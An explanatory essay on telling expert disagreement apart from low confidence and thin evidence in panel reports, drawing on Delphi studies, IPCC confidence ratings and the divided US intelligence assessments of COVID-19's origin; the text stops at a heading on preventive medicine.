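# Reporting expert disagreement as a separate verdict in forecasts and risk assessments

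## Disagreement, low confidence and thin evidence

Governments, hospitals and companies often have to act before anyone can settle a question by measurement, so they seek advice from a panel, a group of experts or forecasters who answer the same question for a joint report. The panel's verdict is the category in which the report places their answer, such as "likely", "insufficient evidence" or "experts disagree". When the members cannot agree, they can write a split verdict, which states the rival judgments and how many members hold each, and gives no joint answer. They can also combine their probabilities into a single pooled forecast, or settle on a middle position and mark it "low confidence". A reader who sees only an average or a "low confidence" label may not learn that the panel split.

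In the spring of 2011, American intelligence analysts and officials debated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that the estimates ran from 30 or 40% up to 95%, and that President Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading. They argue that one can always condense such a range into a single, clearer number. But quite different states of opinion can produce the same range, so a reader needs to know what it represents before taking that advice.

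### Probability, confidence and the Delphi method

A probability forecast gives the chance that a statement is true, as a number between 0 and 100%. Confidence is separate from that number. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser define it as the degree to which analysts believe they have a sound basis for their estimate. They give the example of a political analyst who puts a candidate's chance of winning at 50%, which she might do because a rigorous study shows an even race or because she hasn't looked at the race at all.

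A high probability can also come with low confidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that the site belonged to a weapons programme, but he could not find the programme's other parts, so he offered the judgment with low confidence. Bush's policy of preemption required an imminent threat, and he decided against a strike.

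American intelligence guidelines use a single confidence scale to cover the quality and quantity of information, gaps in knowledge and the strength of inferences. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this is too vague, and divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate would change with new information. Disagreement affects confidence ratings through the range of reasonable opinion. An analyst who sees competent colleagues defending very different answers has good reason to lower her confidence, but her reader then cannot tell whether "low confidence" means poor evidence or divided colleagues.

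Many panels exchange views by the Delphi method, which grew out of Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer's 1953 work at the RAND Corporation. Members answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers send back a summary, typically the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles (which bound the middle half of the answers), sometimes with members' reasons, and ask again. After several rounds, they take a statistic of the final answers as the group's response. Dalkey (1969) explains in *The Delphi Method* that anonymity weakens the influence of dominant individuals and that controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant talk. Using a statistic eases the pressure to conform, because members don't have to agree for the group to have an answer.

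Dalkey and Helmer, who invented the Delphi method, presented it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. In the version described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), the organisers invite members whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend or reconsider them.

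The value of the resulting agreement is less clear. In 1968 Dalkey's team asked students, mostly from UCLA, almanac questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. First-round answers varied widely. In the second round they converged, though a large range remained. The group median became more accurate more often than not, but only slightly, so agreement grew faster than accuracy. Dalkey also found that average error rose with the spread of first-round answers, so a sponsor who receives only the median loses a useful warning. He still considered it an advantage to replace diverse answers with one representative opinion, though he raised in a footnote the alternative of giving decision-makers the full distribution. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) rejected conventional Delphi altogether as unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Even so, panel members need some such exchange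 before anyone can say that they disagree, because until they have heard one another, their differences may only reflect who has read what.

### Three panels and a coin

Disagreement means panel members hold incompatible judgments on the same question after sharing their evidence and reasons. Low confidence means experts give a judgment but think it is weakly supported. Thin evidence means there is too little data or literature to support a judgment, whether or not the experts agree.

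Suppose the owner of an old dam asks three panels of ten engineers each whether the dam will fail within thirty years.

| Panel | What the ten members answer | Average | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten say 50% | 50% | None |
| B | Five say 5%, five say 95% | 50% | 5% to 95% |
| C | All ten decline a single number and give the range 5% to 95% | No single numbers to average | 5% to 95% |

An owner who asks only for averages gets 50% from both panel A and panel B, but nobody on panel B believes 50%. Half its members think the dam is almost certainly sound, and half think it will almost certainly fail. An owner who asks only for the span gets the same answer from panels B and C, even though the members of panel C all agree that the records don't support a range narrower than 5% to 95%.

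Panel A's answer also leaves out how confident its members are. Ten statisticians who put the chance of heads on a fair coin at 50% are unanimous and highly confident, and further study of the coin will not change their estimate. Ten engineers might also agree on 50%, but with low confidence, because they see no reason to lean either way. One good survey of the foundations could change all their estimates to 10% or to 90%.

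Each of the three conditions can occur without the others. Panel B may have decades of good readings and ten members who are each very confident in their own number, so that disagreement is its only problem. The engineers on panel A may have plenty of studies and agree with one another, but be unsure because they suspect that all the studies share a flaw. Thin evidence by itself is an odder case, since it requires people not to notice that their evidence is thin. Friedman and Zeckhauser point to the worry that jurors can become convinced of a defendant's guilt without reliable evidence. Twelve such jurors would agree and feel sure despite having very little evidence. In practice the conditions often occur together, because members with little data fall back on their prior beliefs, which differ.

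The owner's next step depends on which condition she faces. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that decision-makers who aren't told how strong or weak the evidence is have to guess. Panel C has given her a reason to collect more data by drilling boreholes, installing gauges and searching the archives. Drilling may not resolve panel B's disagreement, because each camp can fit the new samples into its own account of how dams fail. She would do better to find the premise they disagree about, then look for an observation whose result they would predict differently. An AI developer is in the same position when its assessors disagree about whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards.

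### Where experts part

Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Why do experts disagree?*, identified ten causes of disagreement from a literature review and interviews with a small number of experts, and illustrated them with examples from health and nutrition. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, sort the premises of arguments about AI risk into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. For someone trying to understand a divided panel, these lists reduce to four explanations: the members have different evidence, causal models, values or readings of the question.

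Differences in evidence are the easiest to resolve. Deroover and colleagues mention causes such as paywalled papers, new data that spread slowly, and firms with an incentive to withhold what they know. Sharing evidence should remove most of these differences, and those it removes do not count as disagreement in the sense defined above. A harder difference remains when members have read the same studies but weigh them differently.

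Disagreements about causal models are more fundamental. Half of panel B may believe that seepage is washing out the clay under the dam, while the other half believes that the clay swells and seals itself. Disagreements about intermediate forecasts, such as how often severe floods will come, play a similar role. Koçak and colleagues offer some evidence of how much these premises matter. They used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, and looked for "root" divergences, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. On existential risk from AI, causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots but 28.6% of the premises, and forecasts made up 25.7% of the roots but 10.7% of the premises. Claims about current facts made up 19.0% of the roots and 38.6% of the premises.

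But most of the paired guests never answered each other, and Koçak and colleagues accept that a real exchange could resolve some differences and create new ones. The figures therefore show where the guests' arguments differ, but not what a panel would still dispute after a Delphi exercise. Koçak and colleagues also cite a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months. That project, too, traced the dispute more to causal models and forecasts than to morals, and the experts' views converged little.

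Experts' values seldom change their probability that a dam will fail, but they matter when the verdict is a word like "safe" or "acceptable". Two guests in the podcast study, Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman, disagreed about AI companions. Huberman disputed whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good in question, but did not contest the reductions in loneliness that Kuyda reported. Another trial on loneliness would not resolve their disagreement. A panel divided in this way can at least separate the factual question from the evaluative one, and may find that it agrees on the facts.

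When members have read the question differently, their disagreement is only apparent. Deroover and colleagues use a definition in which two claims conflict only if nobody could believe both at once. "Wine is good for your heart" and "wine increases your risk for cancer" do not conflict under this definition, though they leave a reader unsure whether to drink wine. Suppose five members of panel B took "fail" to mean that the dam collapses, and the other five took it to mean a leak bad enough to need major repair. If all ten were asked both questions, they may well agree on 5% for collapse and 95% for a leak.

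Mistakes of this kind may be common. Koçak and colleagues paired optimists' conclusions with pessimists' and tested whether one person could consistently hold both. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82.0% of pairs on existential risk, but in 36.9% on employment and 25.7% on AI and human relationships. Before a panel reports a split, its chair should ask each camp to answer the question as the other camp understood it.

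Deroover and colleagues also list incompetence and conflicts of interest. These can explain why a person holds a premise, but they do not identify the premise. Outsiders also invoke them too readily, since many lay readers, according to the same study, explain expert conflict mainly by the experts' credibility. Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, argues that disagreement on one issue gives outsiders a reason to trust experts on the theories they agree about. If he is right, a panel can admit a split on one question without weakening its unanimous answers to the rest.

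### One dissenter, and members who abstain

If nine engineers on a panel say 5%, one says 95%, and nobody moves after hearing the others, the panel disagrees under the definition, which sets no minimum number of dissenters. The usual summaries describe this poorly, because the average is 14%, which no member believes, and the median is 5%, which leaves out the dissenter. A split verdict of nine to one loses no information. Deciding whether a single dissenter justifies making disagreement the headline requires a measure of spread and a cut-off, as does the case of two members who say 48% and 52%.

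Under Helmer-Hirschberg's rule, the organisers ask a lone dissenter to defend their answer because it falls outside the middle half. But panel B's quartiles are 5% and 95%, so every answer is on the edge of the middle half, none is outside it, and the organisers have nobody to question. An even split can therefore go through the procedure without anyone having to give reasons, even though reasons matter most in that case.

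If six members answer 5% and four abstain, the panel does not yet disagree about the dam, because the four have not offered a rival probability. Some may have abstained because the question lies outside their field, in which case they have made no judgment. Others may think that the records cannot support any number, which contradicts the six, who think that the records support 5%. The panel then disagrees about the state of the evidence, though not about the dam's prospects. The chair has to ask the four why they abstained, because treating them as missing answers would produce a unanimous 5% that may hide this disagreement, while counting them as dissenters may report opposition to the figure that does not exist. Panel C does not raise this problem, because all ten of its members declined to give a single number for the same reason.

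### Deep uncertainty

The widely used term "deep uncertainty" is defined to cover both not knowing and not agreeing. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, applies it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables, and the value of the possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* now applies both conditions to "experts or stakeholders".

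Panels B and C both qualify as deep uncertainty, and there is little reason to separate them for Lempert and colleagues' purpose. They wanted strategies that do reasonably well across a very large number of plausible futures, judged by the values of many different parties, rather than a strategy that is best under one agreed forecast, which neither panel supplies. The dam's owner might lower the water level on the strength of either answer, since doing so costs little if the dam is sound and would be valuable if it is not. But if she also wants to learn more before the next decision, she cannot tell from the label "deep uncertainty" whether to pay for boreholes or to have the two camps of engineers meet again.

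## Low agreement as a rating in climate assessments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has an official way to distinguish a lack of knowledge from disagreement. The scientists who write its reports from the published literature rate the evidence and the agreement separately for each main finding. They then usually combine the two ratings into a single level of confidence. The reports' summaries, which governments approve line by line, mostly give the combined rating.

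### From two ratings to one

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the procedure. A team first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results. The team then rates agreement across the scientific community, not only among themselves, as low, medium or high. Agreement is high when a finding follows from an established explanation, and lower when scientists are still weighing competing or speculative ones. Consistency between studies counts towards the evidence rating, so agreement can still be low when ten weak studies give the same answer but specialists dispute whether to trust any of them.

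The ratings form a grid of nine cells, and the team's next step depends on the cell.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Give confidence or a probability if possible | Give confidence or a probability if possible | Give confidence or a probability |
| Medium agreement | No specific instruction | No specific instruction | Give confidence or a probability if possible |
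| Low agreement | Give only the two ratings | No specific instruction | Give confidence or a probability if possible |

Where teams need to assign a confidence level only "if possible", a team that cannot do so prints the pair of ratings instead, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". Otherwise it chooses one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement, but Mastrandrea and colleagues give no formula, and they accept that different teams could assign different levels to the same combination. They also ask teams to use "low" and "very low" confidence only for matters of major concern and to explain why they report them. Readers may therefore never see a rating for a less important disputed finding.

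A team can add a probability when it has a basis for calculating one, such as a statistical analysis, model results or a formal survey of experts. It may use fixed terms such as "likely" (66 to 100%) and "very likely" (90 to 100%), though Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer exact figures when the information allows them. The team should normally give an event a probability only when its confidence is high or very high, and it then doesn't have to state the confidence level. If scientists understand the underlying processes poorly or cannot measure them, the team should assign no confidence level and give only the two ratings. If a quantity could be either positive or negative, the team should describe the evidence for each possibility. It must not use "about as likely as not" (33 to 66%) to express a lack of knowledge, because that would make an unstudied question look like one with roughly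 even odds.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion, much as in the first round of a Delphi exercise, but they don't ask teams to publish these assessments. A rating of "low agreement" therefore gives readers less information than a split verdict would. It shows that the field is divided, but not how many people hold each view or whether the author team was itself divided.

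### What a confidence level leaves out

There are nine cells but only five confidence levels, so some cells share a level. "Medium confidence" can describe a finding that specialists accept based on a few studies, or one with many good studies that specialists interpret in opposite ways. Teams may also give different levels to the same cell, so even a reader who knows the grid well cannot infer the ratings from the level.

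The IPCC addresses this by requiring each team to write what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and the degree of agreement behind each key finding. Readers can find this information by following a finding back to its chapter, but a minister who reads only the summary won't see it.

In 2010, the InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended that all three working groups use the two-part scale of evidence and agreement in their summaries. In the 2007 assessment, only the group on reducing emissions had relied on these ratings. The group on physical science had mostly used probabilities, and the group on impacts had used a mixture of probability and confidence. The heads of the working groups replied in the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* that evidence and agreement would now be the basis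 of every key finding. However, they placed the required account of both in the chapters and let teams print only the confidence level in a summary.

In its earlier guidance, the IPCC (2005) defined confidence as odds, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct and "low confidence" about 2 in 10. A statement made with low confidence was thus probably false. The Council also objected to attaching such numbers to vaguely defined outcomes, and the 2010 guidance did drop them, so low confidence no longer implies that a statement is probably false.

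### The missing best estimate of climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2007 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C and a best estimate of 3°C. In its 2013 report on the physical science, it widened the likely range to 1.5 to 4.5°C and gave no best estimate. In a footnote to the summary, it attributed the omission to a lack of agreement between the studies and lines of evidence it had assessed. Studies based on the warming observed since the nineteenth century had tended to produce lower values than many climate models did.

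The IPCC left out a best estimate, though it could easily have printed the midpoint of its range. It had high confidence in the range as a whole, and a reader who saw only that label might have assumed that scientists also agreed on the middle. Leaving out the best estimate corrected that impression, but it was not a split verdict, because the summary did not list the rival values or how many experts favoured each. The conflict was also between methods, so a single scientist could have found it.

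In 2021 the IPCC restored the best estimate of 3°C and narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. It gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, with only medium confidence in the upper limit. A better understanding of where the Earth had warmed explained much of the earlier disagreement between methods. Parts of the ocean had warmed slowly during the historical period, which affected clouds and let the planet shed heat more easily than it will once those regions warm further. Calculations that assumed the historical response would continue had therefore tended to underestimate the eventual warming. Researchers had also revised their estimates of past temperatures, the forces driving the warming and the heat the planet was accumulating. Once the IPCC accounted for all this, the methods largely agreed.

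The IPCC had reason not to give 3°C as its best estimate in 2013, even though that was the midpoint of its range and later became the best estimate. It had no settled explanation for the low values, and they might have turned out to be right. An average would have given the same number without the reasons that later supported it. The case also fits the advice to a divided panel to look for the premise in dispute, which here was that the climate would go on responding as it had so far. A longer temperature record alone would probably not have exposed the problem with that premise.

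### Regional maps with two kinds of blank

The maps in the summary of the IPCC's 2021 report mark disagreement and limited evidence differently. They divide the inhabited world into 45 regions, each drawn as a hexagon, and show changes in hot extremes, heavy rain and drought since the 1950s. A coloured hexagon means at least medium confidence in an increase or a decrease. A striped hexagon means low agreement on the type of change, and a grey one means that limited data or literature prevented an assessment.

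| Regions, out of 45 | Increase | Decrease | Low agreement | Limited data or literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot extremes | 41 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Heavy precipitation | 19 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Agricultural and ecological drought | 12 | 1 | 28 | 4 |

If the IPCC had used a single "low confidence" mark, the maps of rain and drought would have looked about equally uncertain, with 26 and 32 blank regions. The separate marks show that, for heavy rain, most of these regions lack data or studies, so governments there might start with rain gauges and the recovery of old records. For drought, most have been studied enough for the results to conflict, and more measurements of the same kind may not resolve the conflict. A striped hexagon needs careful reading because the rating applies to the region as a whole. Specialists may agree that one part of the region has become wetter and another drier.

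The same maps show how confident the IPCC is that human activity contributed to each change, with three dots for high confidence, two for medium and one for low. The single dot is filled where agreement is limited and hollow where evidence is limited. The IPCC kept the "low confidence" label and needed only one extra symbol in the key to show the reason for it.

### Conflicting models and conflicting experts

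Other maps in the 2021 report show projections from many climate models. A map of the average projection can hide a split between the models, as the average of panel B did. Suppose 30 models project future rainfall at some location. Twelve show a large increase, twelve a large decrease and six hardly any change. The average change is close to zero, as it would be if all 30 showed hardly any change.

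To separate these cases, the IPCC checked how many models projected a change larger than natural variability would normally produce, and how many agreed on its direction. It then sorted each location into one of three categories:

- **Robust signal:** at least 66% of the models show a change above the variability threshold, and at least 80% of all models agree on the direction.
- **No change or no robust signal:** fewer than 66% show a change above the threshold.
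- **Conflicting signals:** at least 66% show a change above the threshold, but fewer than 80% of all models agree on the direction.

In the rainfall example, 24 of the 30 models (80%) exceed the threshold, but at most 18 (60%) agree on the direction of change, so the IPCC would mark the location as having conflicting signals. If all 30 models projected hardly any change, the location would fall under "no change or no robust signal".

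Conflict between models is different from disagreement among experts. A model calculates its result from equations and settings, whereas an expert makes a judgment and can revise it after hearing other experts' reasons. Many models also share code and assumptions, so twelve of them may provide less evidence than twelve independent opinions. In the rainfall example, climate scientists may all favour the wetter projections because they know that the drier models misplace a rain belt. They may also distrust a result that every model produces if they suspect a shared error.

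In its 2021 report, the IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity even though the latest models gave a wider spread of values than the previous generation. It also had other evidence, including observations and reconstructions of ancient climates, and did not treat each model's value as a vote it had to count.

### How IPCC authors apply the scale

The guidance can only separate evidence from agreement if authors apply it in similar ways. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed scientists contributing to the sixth assessment and its special reports. They sent out the online questionnaire in 2018, and 346 people opened it, though many skipped questions. For each of seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement, respondents chose a confidence level or answered that they would not use a confidence statement.

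Only 12% of respondents declined to give a confidence level for low evidence with low agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to report only the two ratings in this case, so most respondents would have merged the ratings where the guidance asks them not to. The share who declined was 14% for robust evidence with low agreement, 12% for low evidence with high agreement, and 3% when both ratings were at their highest. Authors seem to notice that mixed cases are harder to reduce to one word, but the great majority still give one.

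Respondents also gave slightly more weight to evidence than to agreement when they chose a confidence level, and agreement made more difference when the evidence was robust. Kause and colleagues suggest that evidence weighed more because the guidance lists several aspects of it to consider but offers little help with judging agreement. A drop in agreement therefore lowers the confidence level less than a similar drop in evidence, so a dispute can have little effect on the published rating.

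The survey also tested whether authors keep confidence separate from probability. Respondents saw phrases such as "likely" paired with either high or medium confidence and gave the range of probabilities they thought each phrase meant. The official meaning of "likely" is the same in both cases.

| Phrase | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
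| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

With medium confidence, the ranges widened and moved towards 50%. Many respondents had evidently changed the probability itself because the support was weaker. If a team lowers its confidence because experts in a field disagree, readers like these would think the event is closer to an even chance, even if none of those experts thinks so.

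Nearly half of those who opened the survey did not state their discipline, and the people who answered may have cared more about uncertainty language than their colleagues did. Kause and colleagues report that 81% of physical scientists followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers, but the physical-science figure is based on only 16 people. The comments help explain why some social scientists might be reluctant. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" This author wanted the report to set out the different perspectives when schools of thought disagree. Another respondent already reported only evidence and agreement, and did not believe that a single confidence statement could express both.

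### Other criticism, and the seventh assessment

Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, examined three special reports that the IPCC published after its fifth assessment and found that the use of confidence terms had continued to grow. This was despite critics' complaints that teams applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its three scales were unclear. Citing Janzwood's interviews, Kause and colleagues report that some authors treat confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others use confidence to judge the quality of a probability estimate.

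It can also be unclear which claim a confidence level applies to. In *Medium confusion*, published by Future Earth in 2014, Jon Turney discussed a sentence on tipping points from the IPCC's report on impacts. The first half said that the warming needed to trigger them was uncertain, the second half said that the risk of crossing several of them rises with temperature, and the sentence ended with "medium confidence". Turney could not tell whether the label covered both halves or only the second. He also quoted two defenders of the general approach. James Painter, who studies how journalists report climate risk, argued that policymakers need both the probability and confidence scales, since they might ignore an improbable event unless they also hear that scientists are confident it would do great damage. The statistician David Spiegelhalter sympathised with the attempt to report probabilities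 together with confidence in the underlying evidence. Both comments support keeping confidence separate from probability, but neither addresses how the confidence level combines evidence and agreement.

More recent critics focus on how IPCC authors reach their ratings. Miersch and Minx, in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, argue that the IPCC's assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards in health research. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, add that confidence statements often rest on expert judgment instead of a process that others could repeat. Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance, co-wrote the 2026 paper. It proposes basing the ratings on systematic reviews, at least for studies of how past policies worked. This would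 make it easier to check why a team chose a given level, but a clearer record in the chapter would not by itself put the disagreement into the summary.

The IPCC has begun its seventh assessment without replacing the 2010 grid, as far as its public documents show. In February 2026 it held a workshop on assessment methods in Reading, England, and said the results would guide the writing of the new reports (IPCC, 2026). The workshop's *Background material* (IPCC, 2026), which the IPCC has not formally endorsed, reproduces the grid and cites the 2010 guidance. It also describes GRADE, the rating system used in health research, as a complement to that guidance. GRADE lists inconsistency between studies separately from imprecision and risk of bias, so a reader who sees the separate judgments can tell whether conflicting results lowered the rating.

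In March 2026, governments postponed a wider review of the IPCC's principles and procedures to later sessions, but work on the reports has continued. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of the first draft on physical science for 10 August to 2 October, so any new rule on reporting disagreement would now come after the drafting teams had rated many of their findings.

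## Split verdicts and recorded dissent in intelligence and medicine

The IPCC's "low agreement" rating leaves out how many scientists hold each view. The American government has published roughly that information about its intelligence agencies' views on the origin of COVID-19. Panels in medicine and food safety handle conflicting evidence and opinion differently, and some of their reports give much less detail.

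### Reports without a unanimous answer

Panel B's ten engineers divided evenly between 5% and 95%. If their report sets out both positions but gives no joint answer, the dam's owner has received a split verdict. When nine members say 5% and one says 95%, a panel may adopt 5% as its answer and print the tenth engineer's reasons in an appendix. That report is a majority finding with a dissenting note. Both reports disclose the disagreement, but only the majority finding gives the owner an answer that the panel endorses as a body.

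An abstention is one member's decision to give no judgment, whereas an "insufficient evidence" finding, such as panel C's, is the panel's judgment about the records rather than the dam.

A dissenter can also argue that the evidence is insufficient. In an October 2002 document, most American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the same document, saying that the available evidence was inadequate to support that judgment.

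### The American rules on confidence and differing views

The 2002 estimate also used confidence language without explaining it, according to National Intelligence University, the intelligence agencies' own college. The estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require checks, in a 2004 law, on how well intelligence reports express uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 put that requirement into practice in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015.

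Intelligence analysts must express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "likely" or "probable" for 55 to 80% and "roughly even chance" for 45 to 55%. The IPCC uses "likely" for 66 to 100%, so the word covers different ranges in the two bodies' reports. Analysts rate their confidence separately, based on the sources, the reasoning and their grasp of the topic, and must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

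The directive also states that significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies, should be "fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", meaning the officials who read the reports. It doesn't say whether the report should name the agencies, count them or give their reasons. It also gives no specific instruction for disagreement among analysts within one agency.

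Other parts of the directive make it harder to report that no answer exists. A report should open with a clear main message, and analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce their risk of being wrong. An agency whose analysts cannot settle on an answer may be following the evidence, but it can seem to be avoiding a difficult judgment.

### The origin of COVID-19

In 2021, President Biden asked the intelligence agencies to update their view of how the virus first infected humans, and they spent 90 days doing so. ODNI (2021) released the main findings on 27 August and the full assessment, in declassified form, on 29 October. The agencies considered two explanations, natural exposure to an infected animal and an incident associated with a laboratory, and all thought both were plausible.

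The table shows the position in 2021 and in two later updates. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), which brings together senior analysts to coordinate joint assessments, gave its own judgment alongside those of the agencies.

| | Natural exposure | Laboratory or research-related incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the NIC, low confidence | One agency, moderate confidence | Three agencies |
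| June 2023 | Four agencies and the NIC | FBI and Department of Energy | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the NIC | FBI, Department of Energy and CIA | Not clear from the published accounts |

The 2021 figures come from ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*. The summary is a split verdict because it describes the agencies as divided and adopts neither explanation. If ODNI had followed the larger group and reported a natural origin with low confidence, readers would not have learned that one agency favoured a laboratory incident and was more confident than any agency on the other side.

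The assessment sometimes combines confidence and likelihood. In one sentence, most agencies assess "with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered". This appears to break the directive, because "probably" is one of the fixed terms for likelihood, meaning 55 to 80%. The statements on origin use "most likely", which is not on the list. With only two explanations under consideration, an agency could use "most likely" for anything from a slight lean to near certainty.

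The difference between the agencies meets the definition of disagreement, because they had exchanged evidence and arguments before taking their positions. ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, the fuller version, describes a two-day meeting in June 2021 at which analysts compared individual reports with each explanation. They found most of the reporting consistent with both explanations and judged the inconsistent reports not credible. The NIC later held a debate in which teams tried to strengthen the case for each side.

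The agencies still weighed the same material differently. The virus's closest known relatives in bats came from Yunnan Province, far from Wuhan. Those who favoured a laboratory incident noted that researchers had brought samples from such places to the city. Those who favoured a natural origin replied that the animal trade can also carry a virus a long way. The closest known relative of the first SARS virus also came from Yunnan, although that outbreak began hundreds of kilometres away in Guangdong. The agencies therefore couldn't use the distance from Yunnan to tell which explanation was right.

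A researcher who caught the virus from a wild bat while collecting samples could count as either a natural infection or a research accident. Analysts classed such a case as a laboratory-associated incident, so their disagreement did not come from defining this case differently.

ODNI explains that most agencies could not go above low confidence because the available information did little to distinguish the explanations, and because there were plausible arguments for the opposing one. Low confidence therefore reflected both thin evidence and disagreement, and the public can distinguish the two only because ODNI also published the tally.

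### Divided agencies and divided analysts

The three undecided agencies in the 2021 summary had no single position because their own analysts disagreed. ODNI reports that some favoured a natural origin, some a laboratory origin, and others thought the two equally likely.

The same summary reports that two agencies believed there wasn't enough evidence to judge either way whether the virus had been genetically engineered. A tally would count these two and the three divided agencies as "undecided", but an official would learn different things from them. She could ask each group of analysts in the divided agencies for its reasons, while the other two agencies had told her that they needed better evidence first.

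The agencies that did take a side may have been divided as well. ODNI says the agencies used the joint exercises to firm up their "consensus positions", but doesn't say how many of their analysts disagreed. Suppose that five agencies have ten analysts each. In four of them, six analysts favour a natural origin and four a laboratory, and in the fifth all ten favour a laboratory. The agencies would then split four to one for a natural origin, while the analysts would split 26 to 24 for a laboratory. Nothing suggests the real numbers looked like this, but they can't be ruled out from the published tally.

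The public report of June 2023 (ODNI, 2023) named three of the agencies but left out all confidence levels. It put the FBI and the Department of Energy together on the laboratory side "although for different reasons", without giving the reasons. If the two agencies relied on conflicting assumptions, evidence that supported one agency's case might weaken the other's, and counting them as two agencies on the same side would overstate their agreement.

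The stated reason some agencies were undecided also changed. The 2021 summary referred to analysts who could not agree. In 2023, ODNI wrote that the CIA and another agency could not determine the origin because both explanations relied on significant assumptions or faced conflicting reporting. That sounds like a joint finding about the evidence, though analysts at these agencies may still have been divided.

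### The CIA takes a position

In January 2025 the CIA, which had been undecided, assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and said that both remained plausible. CBS News, which reported the agency's statement, added that the finding did not result from new intelligence.

The CIA's leaders had wanted a clearer answer. KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* cites a senior official as saying that the outgoing director, William Burns, had asked analysts and scientists for a clear determination. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his successor, John Ratcliffe, who already believed the virus had leaked from a laboratory and promised to get the agency "off the sidelines". Ratcliffe released the finding, but the agency had completed the work under Burns.

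An analyst who puts the chance of a laboratory origin at 55% could reasonably call herself undecided, or say with low confidence that a laboratory is more likely. If asked for a clear answer, she might switch from the first description to the second without changing her estimate. That may explain the CIA's change of position, or the agency may have found something when it reanalyzed old material. Its public statement doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the number of agencies favoring a laboratory origin rose from two to three, and someone who followed only the tally might have assumed there was new evidence.

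An NIC memo of 17 January 2025 recorded the change. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the memo through a lawsuit and described it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. Four agencies and the NIC still favoured a natural origin, and two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting. ODNI (2026) released the memo with large parts blacked out, including the names of those two agencies. According to Hart, in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a partisan newsletter, a less redacted copy confirms that the CIA had low confidence. Hart also lists the Energy Department's confidence as low and the FBI's as moderate since 2021.

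The agencies' independence is now disputed. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released documents that she said revealed a cover-up. Her office alleged that Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute, had taken part in discussions related to the intelligence reviews. Çebi Demir reported in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (2026) that nobody had independently verified the documents and that Fauci had repeatedly denied misleading lawmakers or covering up the origins of COVID-19. If one person had influenced several agencies, their matching judgments would be weaker evidence, but readers can't tell from a tally alone whether that happened.

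### The "I statement" in preventive medicine

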